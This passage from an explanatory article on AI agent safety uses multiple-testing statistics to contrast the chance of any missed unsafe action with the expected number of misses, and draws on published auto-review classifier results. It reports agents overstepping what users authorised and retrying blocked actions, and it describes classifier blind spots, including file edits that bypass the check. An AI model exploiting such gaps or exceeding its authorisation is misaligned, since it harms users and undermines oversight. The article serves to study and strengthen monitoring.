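# Chance of any missed unsafe action versus expected number of misses in AI safety guarantees

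## What is a missed unsafe action, and what can be promised about misses?

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools to run commands, edit files, send messages and call other programs. It works through a task by taking many such actions in a row. Some of these actions can do damage. A coding agent might delete a colleague's work or copy a password to a public website, often because the user's instructions were vague and the agent guessed wrong. A common safeguard is to check risky actions before they run. People can do this by clicking "approve" or "deny", but they tire of it. Users of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, accepted 93% of such prompts, according to the company's March 2026 engineering post *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Developers have therefore started to use a second AI model to check the actions.

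The second model is a classifier, a program that sorts its inputs into classes, in this case safe and unsafe. In the textbook arrangement, the agent proposes an action and the classifier scores how dangerous it looks. The system blocks the action if the score reaches a fixed threshold and runs it otherwise. A false positive is a safe action that the system blocks, which wastes the user's time. A miss (short for missed unsafe action; statisticians call it a false negative) is an unsafe action that the classifier passes as safe. Lowering the threshold makes misses rarer and false positives more frequent. Because the scores of safe and unsafe actions overlap in practice, no threshold eliminates both.

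Whether an action is unsafe depends on what it does, and the text of a command does not always reveal that. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "make clean && make", a routine command that removes the results of an earlier build and then builds the program again. In one project folder it deletes only files that the next build will recreate, but in another, whose clean-up instructions differ, it deletes the source code and its whole history. A classifier that receives only the command gets identical input in both cases. If it gives the same answer both times, it either blocks a safe action or misses an unsafe one.

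### The miss rate, and what it is a rate of

The miss rate, ε, is the probability that the classifier passes a given unsafe action as safe. Before deployment, a developer collects a calibration set of n actions labeled "unsafe", scores them with the classifier, and sets the threshold low enough that only a tolerable share would get through. That share is an estimate of ε. The estimate can be too low by chance, because the set is finite, or because the agent later takes actions unlike any in the set.

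The labels can also be wrong. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to label an agent's actions, and a person who independently labelled 50 of them agreed with the model on 44. That is respectable agreement for this kind of work, but a developer who wants to establish a miss rate of 1 in 1,000 needs far more accurate labels. In a set of several thousand actions, a handful of labelling errors would be as many as the misses being counted.

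Once the system is running, the number of misses also depends on how often the agent tries something unsafe. Let m be the number of unsafe actions that reach the classifier in the period the guarantee covers, which might be a day or the whole life of a product. Let N be the number of those actions that the classifier misses, a random count from 0 to m.

Suppose an agent sends 100,000 actions to the classifier in a month, 1% of them are unsafe, and the classifier misses 1 in 1,000 unsafe actions. Then m, the number of unsafe actions, is 1,000, and the expected number of misses is 1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1. If misses are independent, the chance of at least one is about 63%, which is one minus the chance that the classifier catches all 1,000. The 1% is an assumption. For a loose comparison, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimated that 0.8% of the actions in a sample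 of 998,481 were irreversible, but an email to a customer is irreversible and usually harmless.

Both numbers describe the same classifier in the same month, and they are easy to confuse. With one expected miss, more than a third of such months would pass without a miss and about a quarter would have two or more, so the expected number is not a forecast that one miss will happen.

The 1 in 1,000 is the classifier's miss rate per *unsafe* action. Its miss rate per action of any kind is only 1 in 100,000, because 99 out of every 100 actions were safe. Someone who applied the 1 in 1,000 to all 100,000 actions would predict 100 misses instead of one. Conversely, a vendor could make the classifier look better than it is by truthfully advertising that 99.999% of actions involve no miss, when most of that figure would come from the agent's good behaviour.

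Published figures can cause this sort of mix-up. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a comparable system at OpenAI with an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions. Of these, 9,280 stay inside a sandbox (a restricted environment where the agent may act freely) and need no review. An AI reviewer examines the other 720 and refuses 7. The approval rate is therefore 99.93% over all actions and about 99% over the reviewed ones. Neither figure gives the miss rate, because the snapshot does not include how many of the 713 approved actions were unsafe. OpenAI measured the miss rate separately, on synthetic cases of agents overstepping their instructions. The reviewer refused 90.3% of those and missed the other 9.7%.

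### A deployed case: Claude Code auto mode

Anthropic's auto mode, introduced in March 2026, replaces the human who clicks "approve" with a classifier. Actions that only read data and edits to files inside the project folder run without a check. Shell commands, web requests and most other actions go to the classifier. It receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but none of the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't lead it to a bad decision.

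Unlike the textbook arrangement, auto mode has no numerical score or threshold. A fast first stage answers yes or no and is instructed to lean towards blocking. A slower second stage reasons through whatever the first stage flagged and can release it. The definitions still apply, since a miss is still an unsafe action that gets through.

Anthropic tested the full pipeline on three sets of actions. On 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions, the false positive rate was 0.4%. On 1,000 synthetic attempts at data theft, the pipeline missed 5.7%. On 52 real "overeager" actions, in which Claude was trying to help but went beyond what the user had authorised, it missed 17%, or about nine.

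Most of the data-theft misses came from the second stage. The first stage alone missed 18 attempts (1.8%), so the second stage must have released another 39 that the first had flagged. The second stage also cut the false positive rate from 8.5% to 0.4%. Anthropic examined its misses and found that in most of them the classifier had identified the danger but then wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. A user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history.

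If the 17% miss rate is accurate and an agent attempts ten overeager actions, the expected number of misses is 1.7. If the misses are also independent, the chance of at least one is about 84%.

Ten attempts may come sooner than expected, because a blocked agent can try again. Auto mode returns each refusal with a reason and an instruction to find a safer path, and it hands control back to the user after three refusals in a row or twenty in a session. The agent usually finds a safer path. But every further unsafe attempt adds one to m, and an agent that made three unsafe attempts at the same goal would get at least one through about 43% of the time, again assuming independence.

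A rate estimated from 52 cases is imprecise. A standard 95% confidence interval for nine misses out of 52 (by Wilson's method) runs from about 9% to 30%. For the ten overeager actions, that range means 0.9 to 3 expected misses, and a chance of at least one miss between roughly 60% and 97%. The data-theft rate comes from 1,000 cases, so its interval is much narrower, about 4.4% to 7.3%, but those attempts were synthetic.

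The interval also accounts only for random sampling error. Anthropic's 52 actions came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so they exclude overeager actions that nobody noticed. Anthropic also tuned the first stage on its set of real overeager actions, apparently the same 52, which would tend to make the result look better than it should. The first stage's own miss rate on this set, 6.6%, does not correspond to a whole number of actions out of 52. It may be an average over several runs, in which case "nine out of 52" is an approximation.

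The miss rate can change much more with the population of unsafe actions than with sampling error. Ji and colleagues gave Claude Code 128 deliberately ambiguous requests, such as to cancel a user's "stale" jobs on a computing cluster where other people's jobs had similar names. The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something. Of these, 142 were unsafe, and auto mode let 115 of the unsafe actions run (81.0%). But 51 of those 115 were edits to project files, which skip the classifier by design. The classifier received the other 91 unsafe actions and missed 64 (70.3%).

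In this notation, m was 91 and N was 64. The 51 file edits never reached the classifier, so they don't count as misses in this sense, and no guarantee about the classifier, however strong, would cover them, even though they still harm the user. Anyone reading a guarantee about misses should therefore ask which actions never reach the check.

Ji and colleagues stress that neither of their rates is comparable with Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets close together. A miss rate depends on both the classifier and the population of unsafe actions. A guarantee for accidental overreach in ordinary work therefore does not extend to ambiguous clean-up requests, which are a different population.

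Anthropic's newer *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) does not update the 17% figure, but it compares auto mode with human reviewers. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work through a coding session in a test environment. Partway through, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and 143 testers (13.6%) blocked it. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%), a miss rate of about 11%. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat.

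This is strong evidence that auto mode works better than habitual clicking, at least on obviously dangerous commands. It is less clear whether it works better than a careful expert, and Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

The same post reports a test in which Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. Anthropic strengthened the classifier in response, and the classifier's miss rate on the attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic warns against treating 7% as the miss rate on real traffic, since Apollo designed the attacks to find weak points.

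The comparison with the testers shows that one improvement can affect the two measures very differently. If errors are independent, human reviewers would miss an average of 8.6 out of ten dangerous commands like those in that study, and auto mode would miss 1.1. The expected number of misses falls almost eightfold, but the chance of at least one miss falls only from near certainty to about 69%. This is a large gain for someone concerned with total damage, but someone who would be ruined by a single leaked credential is still more likely than not to suffer one.

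### From measured rates to promises

These figures measure how a classifier did on a particular set of past actions. They are not guarantees, and the companies do not present them as such. Anthropic warns in its documentation that auto mode "does not guarantee safety". Trębacz and colleagues do not expect systems of this class ever to provide "deterministic guarantees", meaning promises that hold without exception.

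A developer can still make a statistical promise. Because N is random, the developer cannot promise its value, but can promise a limit on some property of its distribution. One such property is the chance of any miss, which is the probability that N is at least 1. The developer might promise that "the probability that any unsafe action gets through this year is at most 5%". Another property is the expected number of misses, which is the average of N over everything that is random. The promise might then be that "on average, at most five unsafe actions a year get through". The chance of any miss can never exceed 1, while the expected number of misses can be as large as m.

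Either promise requires a figure for m, the number of unsafe actions the agent will attempt, as well as for the miss rate ε. But m depends on the agent, its users and anyone who attacks it, all of which can change after the developer has finished testing the classifier. The promise therefore has to include either a limit on m or a period short enough for the developer to be confident of such a limit.

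Which number to bound depends on how much harm one miss can do. For its August post, Anthropic graded real sessions on a severity scale from 0 (an overwritten scratch file) to 10 (the leak of a company's entire source code). If a single miss can do as much harm as that leak, the setting is high-stakes, and the number to bound is the chance of any miss at all. If each miss does only a little harm and it takes a great many to add up to something unacceptable, the setting is low-stakes, and it is more natural to limit the average number of misses.

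## How is the chance of any miss related to the expected number of misses?

A limit on the expected number of misses is also a limit on the chance of any miss. A limit on the chance of any miss also implies a limit on the expected number, but the implied limit can be a thousand times larger than the limit on the chance. Both facts follow from a few lines of arithmetic and hold whether or not misses are independent.

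### Two inequalities

Take the m unsafe actions one at a time and write down 1 if the classifier misses the action and 0 if it catches it. N is the total of these ones and zeros. The average of a total is the total of the averages, and the average of a number that can only be 1 or 0 is the probability that it is 1. The expected number of misses, E[N], is therefore the sum of the individual miss probabilities:

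E[N] = ε₁ + ε₂ + … + εₘ

When every unsafe action has the same miss rate ε, the expected number of misses is mε. The agent in the earlier example attempts 1,000 unsafe actions in a month and faces a classifier with a miss rate of 1 in 1,000, so the expected number is 1. Expected values add even when the errors depend on one another, so it would still be 1 if the misses tended to cluster in a few months.

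To get the chance of any miss, replace N with min(N, 1), the smaller of N and 1. This is 0 in a month without misses and 1 in every other month, so its average is the probability that N is at least 1. And because min(N, 1) is never larger than N, its average can't be larger either:

P(N ≥ 1) = E[min(N, 1)] ≤ E[N]

By the union bound, the chance that at least one of several events occurs is at most the sum of their chances, which is the expected number of events that occur. The two differ because a month with five misses counts five times toward the expected number of misses but only once toward the chance of any miss.

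The inequality in the other direction uses the fact that N cannot exceed m. In a month without misses, N and m × min(N, 1) are both 0. In any other month the second quantity equals m, and N is at most m. So N never exceeds m × min(N, 1), and taking averages gives E[N] ≤ m × P(N ≥ 1). Dividing by m and joining the two results:

E[N]/m ≤ P(N ≥ 1) ≤ E[N]

Neither limit can be tightened without further assumptions. The chance of any miss equals the upper limit, the expected number of misses, when no month has more than one miss. It equals the lower limit, the expected number divided by m, when the classifier either catches all m unsafe actions or misses all of them.

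### When misses are independent

Independence fixes the chance of any miss exactly. The classifier catches one unsafe action with probability 1 − ε and all m of them with probability (1 − ε)^m, so

P(N ≥ 1) = 1 − (1 − ε)^m ≈ 1 − exp(−mε)

The approximation works because 1 − ε is very close to exp(−ε) when ε is small. It depends only on mε, the expected number of misses, so a thousand unsafe actions at a miss rate of 1 in 1,000 and a million at 1 in 1,000,000 give practically the same chance of any miss, 63%. The approximation is always slightly low because 1 − ε is a little smaller than exp(−ε). For the thousand actions, the error is too small to change the rounded 63%. For ten overeager actions at the 17% miss rate that Anthropic measured, the approximation gives 82% and the exact formula gives 84%.

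The table shows both numbers for an agent that attempts 1,000 unsafe actions. Its last column applies the two inequalities, so it covers every possible pattern of dependence.

| Miss rate (ε) | Expected number of misses | Chance of any miss, if independent | Chance of any miss, lowest and highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.01 | 0.995% | 0.001% to 1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% | 0.01% to 10% |
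| 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 63% | 0.1% to 100% |
| 1 in 100 | 10 | 99.996% | 1% to 100% |

In the first row the two numbers are almost the same, and in the second they differ by about 5%. The gap widens as the expected number nears 1 and continues to grow beyond it, because a probability cannot exceed 1. This is why auto mode's advantage over human reviewers looked so much larger in expected misses than in the chance of any miss. When the expected number is below 1, reducing the miss rate also substantially lowers the chance of any miss. For example, cutting the miss rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 lowers that chance from 63% to 9.5%, although it prevents only 0.9 misses a month on average.

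The expected number of misses equals the chance of at least one miss, plus the chance of at least two, and so on up to m, because a month with N misses counts once in each of the first N terms. The chance of any miss is the first term, so the gap between the two quantities is the sum of the rest. In the running example, with independent misses, the sum begins 0.63 + 0.26 + 0.08 + 0.02, and the remaining terms bring it to 1. When misses are rare and independent, a second miss in the same month is so unlikely that the first term is nearly the whole sum.

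It is easy to overlook that the shortcut 1 − (1 − ε)^n ≈ nε fails when nε is not small. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses it in a footnote about a language model that receives a million queries a day, each with at least a one-in-a-million probability of a harmful output. The footnote correctly concludes that the model would produce at least one harmful output a day on average, but the formula beside that conclusion is 1 − (1 − ε)^n ≈ nε = 1, where n is the number of queries and ε is the probability of a harmful output on each. The right side is the expected number of harmful outputs. The left side is the chance of at least one, which is 0.63 when ε is exactly one in a million. If outputs are independent, about 37% of days would therefore pass without a harmful output. With ten million queries a day, the shortcut would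 give 10, which cannot be a probability.

The slip does not affect the paper's results. When Angell and colleagues later forecast whether any of n new queries will carry a risk above some threshold, they use the full formula, one minus a probability raised to the power n. The footnote is also cautious, since it overstates the chance of harm. Someone who made the opposite mistake, and took a small chance of any miss as proof of a small expected number, could dangerously underestimate the expected number of misses.

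Their experiments also show how quickly the chance of at least one harmful answer rises with repeated sampling. They put 313 harmful requests to five small language models. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, always choosing the likeliest next word, 1.6% of the requests got a harmful answer. When it gave 10,000 randomly sampled answers to each, 74.0% of the requests got at least one. A request with a 1-in-10,000 chance of a harmful answer per sample will almost always look safe in a single trial, but it has a 63% chance of getting at least one harmful answer in 10,000 trials.

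### What each promise implies about the other

Suppose a developer promises that the expected number of misses is at most 0.01. Then, by the union bound, the chance of any miss is at most 1%. This holds for any m and any pattern of dependence.

Now suppose the developer promises only that the chance of any miss among 1,000 unsafe actions is at most 1%. The expected number of misses could then be as high as 10. This would happen if the classifier missed nothing in 99 months out of 100 and let all 1,000 unsafe actions through in the remaining month. If misses were independent, a 1% chance of any miss would mean an expected number of about 0.01, so a customer who assumes independence could underestimate the expected number by a factor of up to about 1,000.

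A bound on the expected number of misses is not always the stronger promise, because it limits the chance of any miss only if the bound is below 1. In a year with 1,000 unsafe actions, a promise that the chance of any miss is at most 5% does not imply that at most five unsafe actions get through on average, since the average could be as high as 50. A promise of at most five misses on average does not imply the 5% limit either, since it could be kept even with at least one miss every year.

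The two numbers also combine differently over several periods. Expected numbers of misses add, so one expected miss a month is twelve a year. If the chance of any miss is 5% each month, the chance over a year is at most 60% by the union bound, and 46% if the months are independent. A developer can make the chance of any miss look small by quoting it for a short period.

### The same two numbers in statistics

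Statisticians met this problem when they began to run many tests on one set of data. A test starts from a default claim, the null hypothesis, which is often that a treatment has no effect. The researcher rejects the null hypothesis when the data would be surprising if it were true. Rejecting a true null hypothesis is called a false rejection, or Type I error. At the usual 0.05 level, a researcher accepts a 5% chance of this error in each test.

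In his 1953 monograph, *The Problem of Multiple Comparisons*, the statistician John Tukey set out what happens to that 5% when there are many tests. Benjamini and Braun (2002) recount one of his examples in *John W. Tukey's Contributions to Multiple Comparisons*. A researcher who runs 250 independent tests at the 0.05 level, when there are no real effects, should expect 12.5 apparently significant results, so finding 18 is not strong evidence of a real effect. The chance of at least one such result is above 99.999%, which would be little help in judging whether 18 is a lot.

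Tukey used "familywise error rate" for the chance of at least one false rejection in a family of tests, and "per-family error rate" for the expected number of false rejections. A family is the set of tests that the researcher chooses to consider together. He thought the difference between the two rates was usually small in practice but that statisticians still needed to recognise it. The difference is large in an example from *Inconsistent Multiple Testing Corrections* (Rubin, 2024), where 100 tests at the 0.05 level have a familywise rate of 0.99 and a per-family rate of 5.

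Both inequalities from the start of this section are standard in this literature. Dudoit, Shaffer and Boldrick (2003) give them in *Multiple Hypothesis Testing in Microarray Experiments*, for experiments that test thousands of genes at once. They also note that the per-family rate is the sum of the error rates of the individual tests, while the familywise rate depends on how the test results vary together.

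To apply this to an AI agent, let the null hypothesis for each action be "this action is unsafe". The system blocks the action unless the classifier finds strong enough evidence against that hypothesis. A miss is then a false rejection, meaning that the system rejected a true hypothesis. The chance of any miss is the familywise error rate, and the expected number of misses is the per-family error rate. The terms can be confusing because a miss is a false positive in this test, but people who think of the classifier as a detector of danger call it a false negative.

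With this null hypothesis, a miss is a false rejection, the error whose rate a standard test fixes in advance. The test does not control the rate of the opposite error, so this choice suits a developer who cares most about misses. *Conformal Alignment* (Gui, Jin and Ren, 2024) makes the same choice for the outputs of AI models, such as draft radiology reports. Its null hypothesis is that a report falls short of the required standard, and rejecting that hypothesis means passing the report to a doctor.

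*Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (Jin and Egami, 2026) applies the idea to decisions about whom to treat, with the null hypothesis that the treatment would harm the person. The method keeps the probability of harming a new person at or below a chosen level α. Jin and Egami note that the expected number harmed among m people is then at most mα, which follows from the sum rule. With α at 1% and 1,000 people, the guarantee allows up to ten people to be harmed on average, and it gives no useful limit on the chance that the treatment harms anyone.

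Their m counts everyone, including people the treatment could not harm, so their α corresponds to the rate of misses per action of any kind, not per unsafe action.

### Why 0.6 can be a good bound or a useless one

The oldest way to control these error rates is the Bonferroni procedure, which divides the total error a researcher will tolerate equally among the tests. To keep the total at 0.05 over 1,000 tests, the researcher runs each test at level 0.00005. Researchers often complain that this is too strict and makes real effects hard to find. For the agent, the equivalent complaint would be that the classifier blocks too many safe actions.

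Gordon, Glazko and colleagues (2007), in *Control of the Mean Number of False Discoveries*, reply that the strictness comes from the 0.05, not from the procedure. The procedure limits the expected number of false rejections under any dependence, and that limit need not be far below 1. In their example, a limit of 0.6 guarantees only a 40% chance of no false rejections, which they call "of little utility". But it is still a demanding limit on the expected number, since averaging fewer than one false rejection among, say, 40,000 hypotheses is a very good record.

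If an agent attempts 40,000 unsafe actions, a classifier needs a miss rate of about 1 in 67,000 to keep the expected number of misses to at most 0.6. That would satisfy an operator who adds up the harm from damaged files. But if a single leaked credential could ruin the operator, the chance of ruin may be as high as 60%, or 45% if misses are independent. Lowering the expected number of misses to 0.05 would require a miss rate twelve times lower, and in general would mean blocking many more safe actions.

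### A dispute over which rate to control

For decades, few statisticians thought it important whether researchers controlled the familywise rate (the chance of any false rejection) or the per-family rate (the expected number of false rejections). Rupert Miller, who wrote a textbook in the 1960s, called the choice "essentially a matter of taste". In 2015 the *Journal of Modern Applied Statistical Methods* published a debate about it, which opened with *Are Per-Family Type I Error Rates Relevant in Social and Behavioral Science?* (Frane, 2015), a case for the neglected per-family rate. Several errors are worse than one, but a family of tests with ten false rejections adds no more to the familywise rate than a family with one. Frane argued that researchers should control the expected number where "every mistake hurts".

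He also argued that newer procedures had made the choice matter more. For example, Holm's procedure sorts the results from strongest to weakest, applies Bonferroni's strict level to the first, and relaxes the level a little after each rejection. This keeps the familywise rate within its limit because false rejections after the first don't raise that rate, although they do raise the expected number of false rejections.

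Frane measured the effect by simulating studies that compared two groups of 50 people with no real difference between them, so every significant result was a false rejection. With five outcomes, each correlated with the others at 0.6, a related procedure by Hommel kept the chance of any false rejection below 0.05, but there was an average of about one false rejection per 15 studies. As the correlation approaches 1, the five tests succeed or fail together and the average approaches 0.25 per study (five times 0.05), the most the second inequality allows. With Bonferroni's procedure, the expected number never exceeded 0.05.

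A classifier with a fixed threshold resembles Bonferroni's procedure more than Holm's because it applies the same standard to every action. An agent's actions arrive one at a time, so the system cannot wait to sort them, as Holm's procedure would require. The particular inflation that Frane found is therefore not a concern here. But his more general point that a familywise guarantee places no separate limit on how many errors a bad case contains still applies.

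Troendle, Martin and Berger (2015) answered in *Per Family Error Rates* that the right rate depends on the decision. In a common kind of medical study, researchers measure several outcomes and recommend a treatment if any one of them improves. A single false rejection is enough to produce a wrong recommendation, and a second doesn't change it. The familywise rate is therefore the right one for this decision, and controlling the per-family rate would make real benefits harder to detect for no gain.

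The two sides disagree less than the debate format suggests. Frane accepts that the familywise rate may be enough when errors after the first are not harmful, and Troendle and colleagues accept that the per-family rate may have a role elsewhere. Both base the choice of rate on whether a second error adds to the harm of the first, and that test suits an AI agent at least as well as a clinical trial.

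Rubin's more radical objection is that researchers often need neither rate. Someone who runs 20 tests at the 0.05 level has a 64% chance of at least one false rejection, but if each test answers a separate question, the error rate for each answer is still 5%. This is persuasive for scientific claims that are judged separately, but much less so for an operator who bears the consequences of every miss, even when the actions are unrelated. The objection does apply to a service with many customers. A customer whose agent attempts three unsafe actions a year should consider the chance of a miss among those three, while the company that runs the service has to consider misses across all customers.

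### Counting only large numbers of misses

The other reply to Frane, Keselman's *Per Family or Familywise Type I Error Control* (2015), recommends neither rate. Keselman prefers measures that make real effects easier to detect. One is the false discovery rate, the average share of rejections that are false, which Gui and colleagues control. For an agent, this would be the average share of approved actions that are unsafe. In the running example, it is about 1 in 99,000 if the classifier approves nearly all the safe actions. This rate is a poor basis for a safety guarantee because doubling the agent's harmless work would halve it without reducing the number of misses.

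Keselman's other suggestion is more useful here. Lehmann and Romano (2005), in *Generalizations of the Familywise Error Rate*, study the chance of k or more false rejections, where the researcher chooses k. For agents, the corresponding quantity is the chance of at least Z misses, where the harm threshold Z is the smallest number of misses that together cause an unacceptable outcome. When Z is 1, this is the chance of any miss.

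The expected number limits this measure too. Whenever N is at least Z, N/Z is at least 1, so the chance of at least Z misses cannot exceed the average of N/Z:

P(N ≥ Z) ≤ E[N]/Z

By Markov's inequality, if the expected number of misses is one a month, the chance of ten or more in a month is at most 10%. Like the union bound, the inequality doesn't require misses to be independent. Lehmann and Romano show by construction that a bound of this kind can be reached. Here, the chance would be exactly 10% if the classifier missed exactly ten of the agent's unsafe actions in one month out of ten and none in the other nine.

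Keselman notes that a guarantee of this kind allows up to Z − 1 errors and treats all higher counts the same. If Z is ten, a month with 1,000 misses counts the same as a month with ten. Even if the chance of ten or more misses among a month's 1,000 unsafe actions is at most 1%, the expected number of misses per month can be almost 19. This happens when 99 months in every 100 have nine misses each and the other month has 1,000.

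Markov's inequality also gives a very loose limit when misses are independent. With one expected miss among 1,000 unsafe actions, it allows up to a 10% chance of ten or more misses, but the actual chance is about 1 in 9 million. Where a real classifier falls between these two figures depends on how strongly its misses cluster.

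## What changes when misses occur together?

Misses cluster when one cause lets several unsafe actions through. Clustering lowers the chance of any miss but leaves the expected number of misses where it was, because a few months with many misses and many months with none can have the same average as a steady trickle. The exact relation is

E[N] = P(N ≥ 1) × E[N | N ≥ 1]

The last term is the average number of misses in a bad month, meaning a month with at least one miss. Months without a miss add nothing to the total, so the overall average is the share of bad months times the average number of misses in those months. With 1,000 unsafe actions a month and independent misses at a rate of 1 in 1,000, 63% of months are bad and have 1.58 misses on average, giving an overall average of one. If bad months had ten misses on average and the overall average were still one, only 10% of months would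 be bad.

A bad month has between 1 and m misses. Putting those two values into the equation gives the limits from the previous section, E[N] and E[N]/m.

### Ten expected misses, arranged differently

Suppose two classifiers each face 1,000 unsafe actions a month and miss ten on average. The scattered classifier misses each unsafe action independently with probability 1%. The blind-spot classifier, the extreme case from the previous section, catches every unsafe action in 99 months out of 100 and misses all 1,000 in the remaining month. The chance of at least one miss in a given month is nearly 100% for the scattered classifier and 1% for the blind-spot classifier.

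Most real classifiers probably fall between the two. The middle rows of this table assume that unsafe actions come in groups of equal size, such as variations on one command, and that the classifier has a 1% chance of missing a whole group and otherwise catches all of it.

| How misses cluster | Expected number of misses | Chance of any miss | Average misses in a bad month | Chance of 100 or more misses |
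|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 10 | 99.996% | 10 | practically 0 |
| In groups of 10 | 10 | 63% | 16 | 1 in 13 million |
| In groups of 100 | 10 | 9.6% | 105 | 9.6% |
| All 1,000 together | 10 | 1% | 1,000 | 1% |

If a single leaked credential would ruin an operator, that operator should much prefer the blind-spot classifier, which is about a hundred times less likely to let one through. For an operator who pays a fixed repair cost per miss and can afford any total, the two classifiers cost the same on average. If 100 misses in a month would put the operator out of business, the scattered classifier is the better choice because it almost never misses that many. The most dangerous row for this last operator is the one with groups of 100, where a single failure produces just enough misses to close the business.

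The value of stopping early also depends on clustering. If the operator halts the agent for the rest of the month at the first miss, the chance of any miss stays the same, but no month has more than one, so the expected number falls to the chance of any miss. It drops from ten to about one for the scattered classifier and from ten to 0.01 for the blind-spot classifier. This assumes that someone notices the first miss immediately, which is difficult because the classifier has just passed the action as safe.

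The chance of any miss also depends on how long a blind spot lasts. If its cause changes from month to month, such as an update to a tool the agent uses, the chance of any miss over a year is about 11%. If it is a permanent flaw that the classifier either has or lacks, the chance is 1% over one year or ten, but a classifier with the flaw misses 12,000 unsafe actions a year. The expected number of misses is 120 a year in both cases.

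### What simulations of correlated tests show

The same effect appears in simulations of multiple statistical tests, where a false rejection corresponds to a miss. In *Behaviour of FWER in Normal Distributions*, Dey (2021) simulated families of 500 tests on data with no real effects. He used Bonferroni's procedure to hold the expected number of false rejections per family at 0.05 and varied the correlation between the test results. The chance of at least one false rejection fell from 4.5% at a correlation of 0.1 to 2.0% at 0.5 and 0.28% at 0.9. By the clustering equation, families with any false rejections had an average of about 1.1, 2.5 and 18, respectively. The 18 is rough because only about 28 of the 10,000 simulated families at that correlation had a false rejection.

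*FWER Goes to Zero for Correlated Normal* (2021) proves that if all the test results share the same positive correlation, however small, the chance of any false rejection under Bonferroni's procedure tends to zero as the number of tests grows, while the expected number of false rejections stays at 0.05. This happens because Bonferroni's threshold gets stricter with every added test, until results pass it mainly when a factor common to all of them takes an extreme value. Such extremes become very rare, but each one produces many false rejections. The convergence is slow, and Dey estimates that getting close to zero takes around 100 million tests. The proof also assumes that test results follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), which nobody has shown for the scores of a classifier that checks agents.

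Clustering also makes a single month a poor guide to the average. Gordon and colleagues, whose defence of Bonferroni's procedure appeared above, simulated 500 experiments that each compared two groups of 43 samples on 1,255 genes, of which 125 really differed. When they set the correlation between genes to 0.4, which they considered moderate, the standard deviation of the number of discoveries (how far it typically falls from its average) was about five times as large as with independent genes. Bonferroni's limit on the expected number of false rejections still held.

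Their discoveries include correct ones, so the factor of five does not describe false rejections alone. But the point still matters to an operator who judges a classifier by its record. If its bad months are independent, the blind-spot classifier has an 89% chance of a perfect first year, even though its expected number of misses is ten a month.

### When nobody knows the miss rate

Misses can cluster even if the classifier's errors are independent, because the developer is unsure of the miss rate and the same rate applies to every action. If the rate is higher than the developer thinks, it is higher for all 1,000 actions.

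Lorenzo Strigini and David Wright studied this problem for safety-critical software, such as the protection systems of nuclear power stations. Strigini and Wright (2014), in *Bounds on survival probability given mean probability of failure per demand*, ask how likely a system is to get through a long series of demands without failing when an assessor knows only the average of the possible failure rates. In the notation used here, with ε̄ for the average miss rate, their result is

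ε̄ ≤ average of [1 − (1 − ε)^m] ≤ 1 − (1 − ε̄)^m ≤ mε̄

The second quantity is the chance of any miss, averaged over the possible values of ε. The last is the expected number of misses, which uncertainty about ε does not affect. The middle inequality follows from Jensen's inequality because (1 − ε)^m, the chance of no misses, is a convex function of ε, meaning its graph bends upward. The possible low values of ε reduce the chance of a miss more than the possible high values raise it, because when a miss is already nearly certain, a higher ε can barely increase its chance, but a much lower ε can make it unlikely.

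For example, a developer might think the miss rate has a 10/11 chance of being 1 in 10,000 and a 1/11 chance of being 1 in 100. The average is 1 in 1,000, so the expected number of misses among 1,000 unsafe actions is one. But the chance of any miss is about 18%, far below the 63% it would be if the miss rate were known to be 1 in 1,000.

In this example, a single miss is also strong evidence that more will follow. If the classifier misses a randomly chosen unsafe action, the probability that it has the high miss rate rises from 1 in 11 to 10 in 11, and the estimated miss rate for the next action rises from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 110. If the miss rate were known and errors were independent, one miss would not change the estimate for the next action.

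Strigini and Wright conclude that an assessor who plugs the average failure rate into the independence formula will never understate the chance of at least one failure. The formula can greatly overstate that chance, however, and this can reverse a comparison between two systems. In their example, one system has a failure rate known to be very close to 1 in 10,000. Over 1,000 demands, it has a 9.5% chance of failing at least once, and its expected number of failures is 0.1. Another system has an average failure rate of 1 in 100, but it is almost certainly either perfect or useless. Over the same 1,000 demands, its chance of failing at least once is only about 1%, although its expected number of failures is 10.

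A classifier with a lower average miss rate is therefore not guaranteed to have a lower chance of any miss. The guarantee holds only while m, the number of unsafe actions, is below roughly the ratio of the higher average miss rate to the lower. If one classifier has half the average miss rate of another, it could still be more likely to miss at least one unsafe action once there are more than about two.

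Whether a buyer should choose the second system depends on what happens after the first miss. Strigini and Wright consider cases in which the first failure ends the system's service, because it destroys something or forces a redesign, so later failures never happen. That fits an aircraft better than a coding agent. When a classifier lets an agent delete the wrong files, the agent usually carries on, and if the true miss rate is the high one, the misses continue until someone finds out. An operator harmed by each miss should consider the expected number of misses as well as the chance of any.

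Testing can resolve much of this uncertainty. If a classifier misses either every unsafe action or none, one test on a known unsafe action shows which, whereas it takes hundreds of tests to identify a classifier that misses a steady 1%. But testing can reveal a flaw only if the flaw is already present during testing and the tests include the kind of action that triggers it.

### Weak spots and repeated attempts

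Classifiers are much better at some kinds of harm than at others. *Poly-Guard* (2025) tested a range of guardrail models, which are classifiers for harmful text, against the published rules of online platforms. On Instagram's rules, the models averaged an F1 score of 0.715 for hate speech but only 0.273 for identity misrepresentation. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of harmful items that a model catches with the share of its alarms that are correct.)

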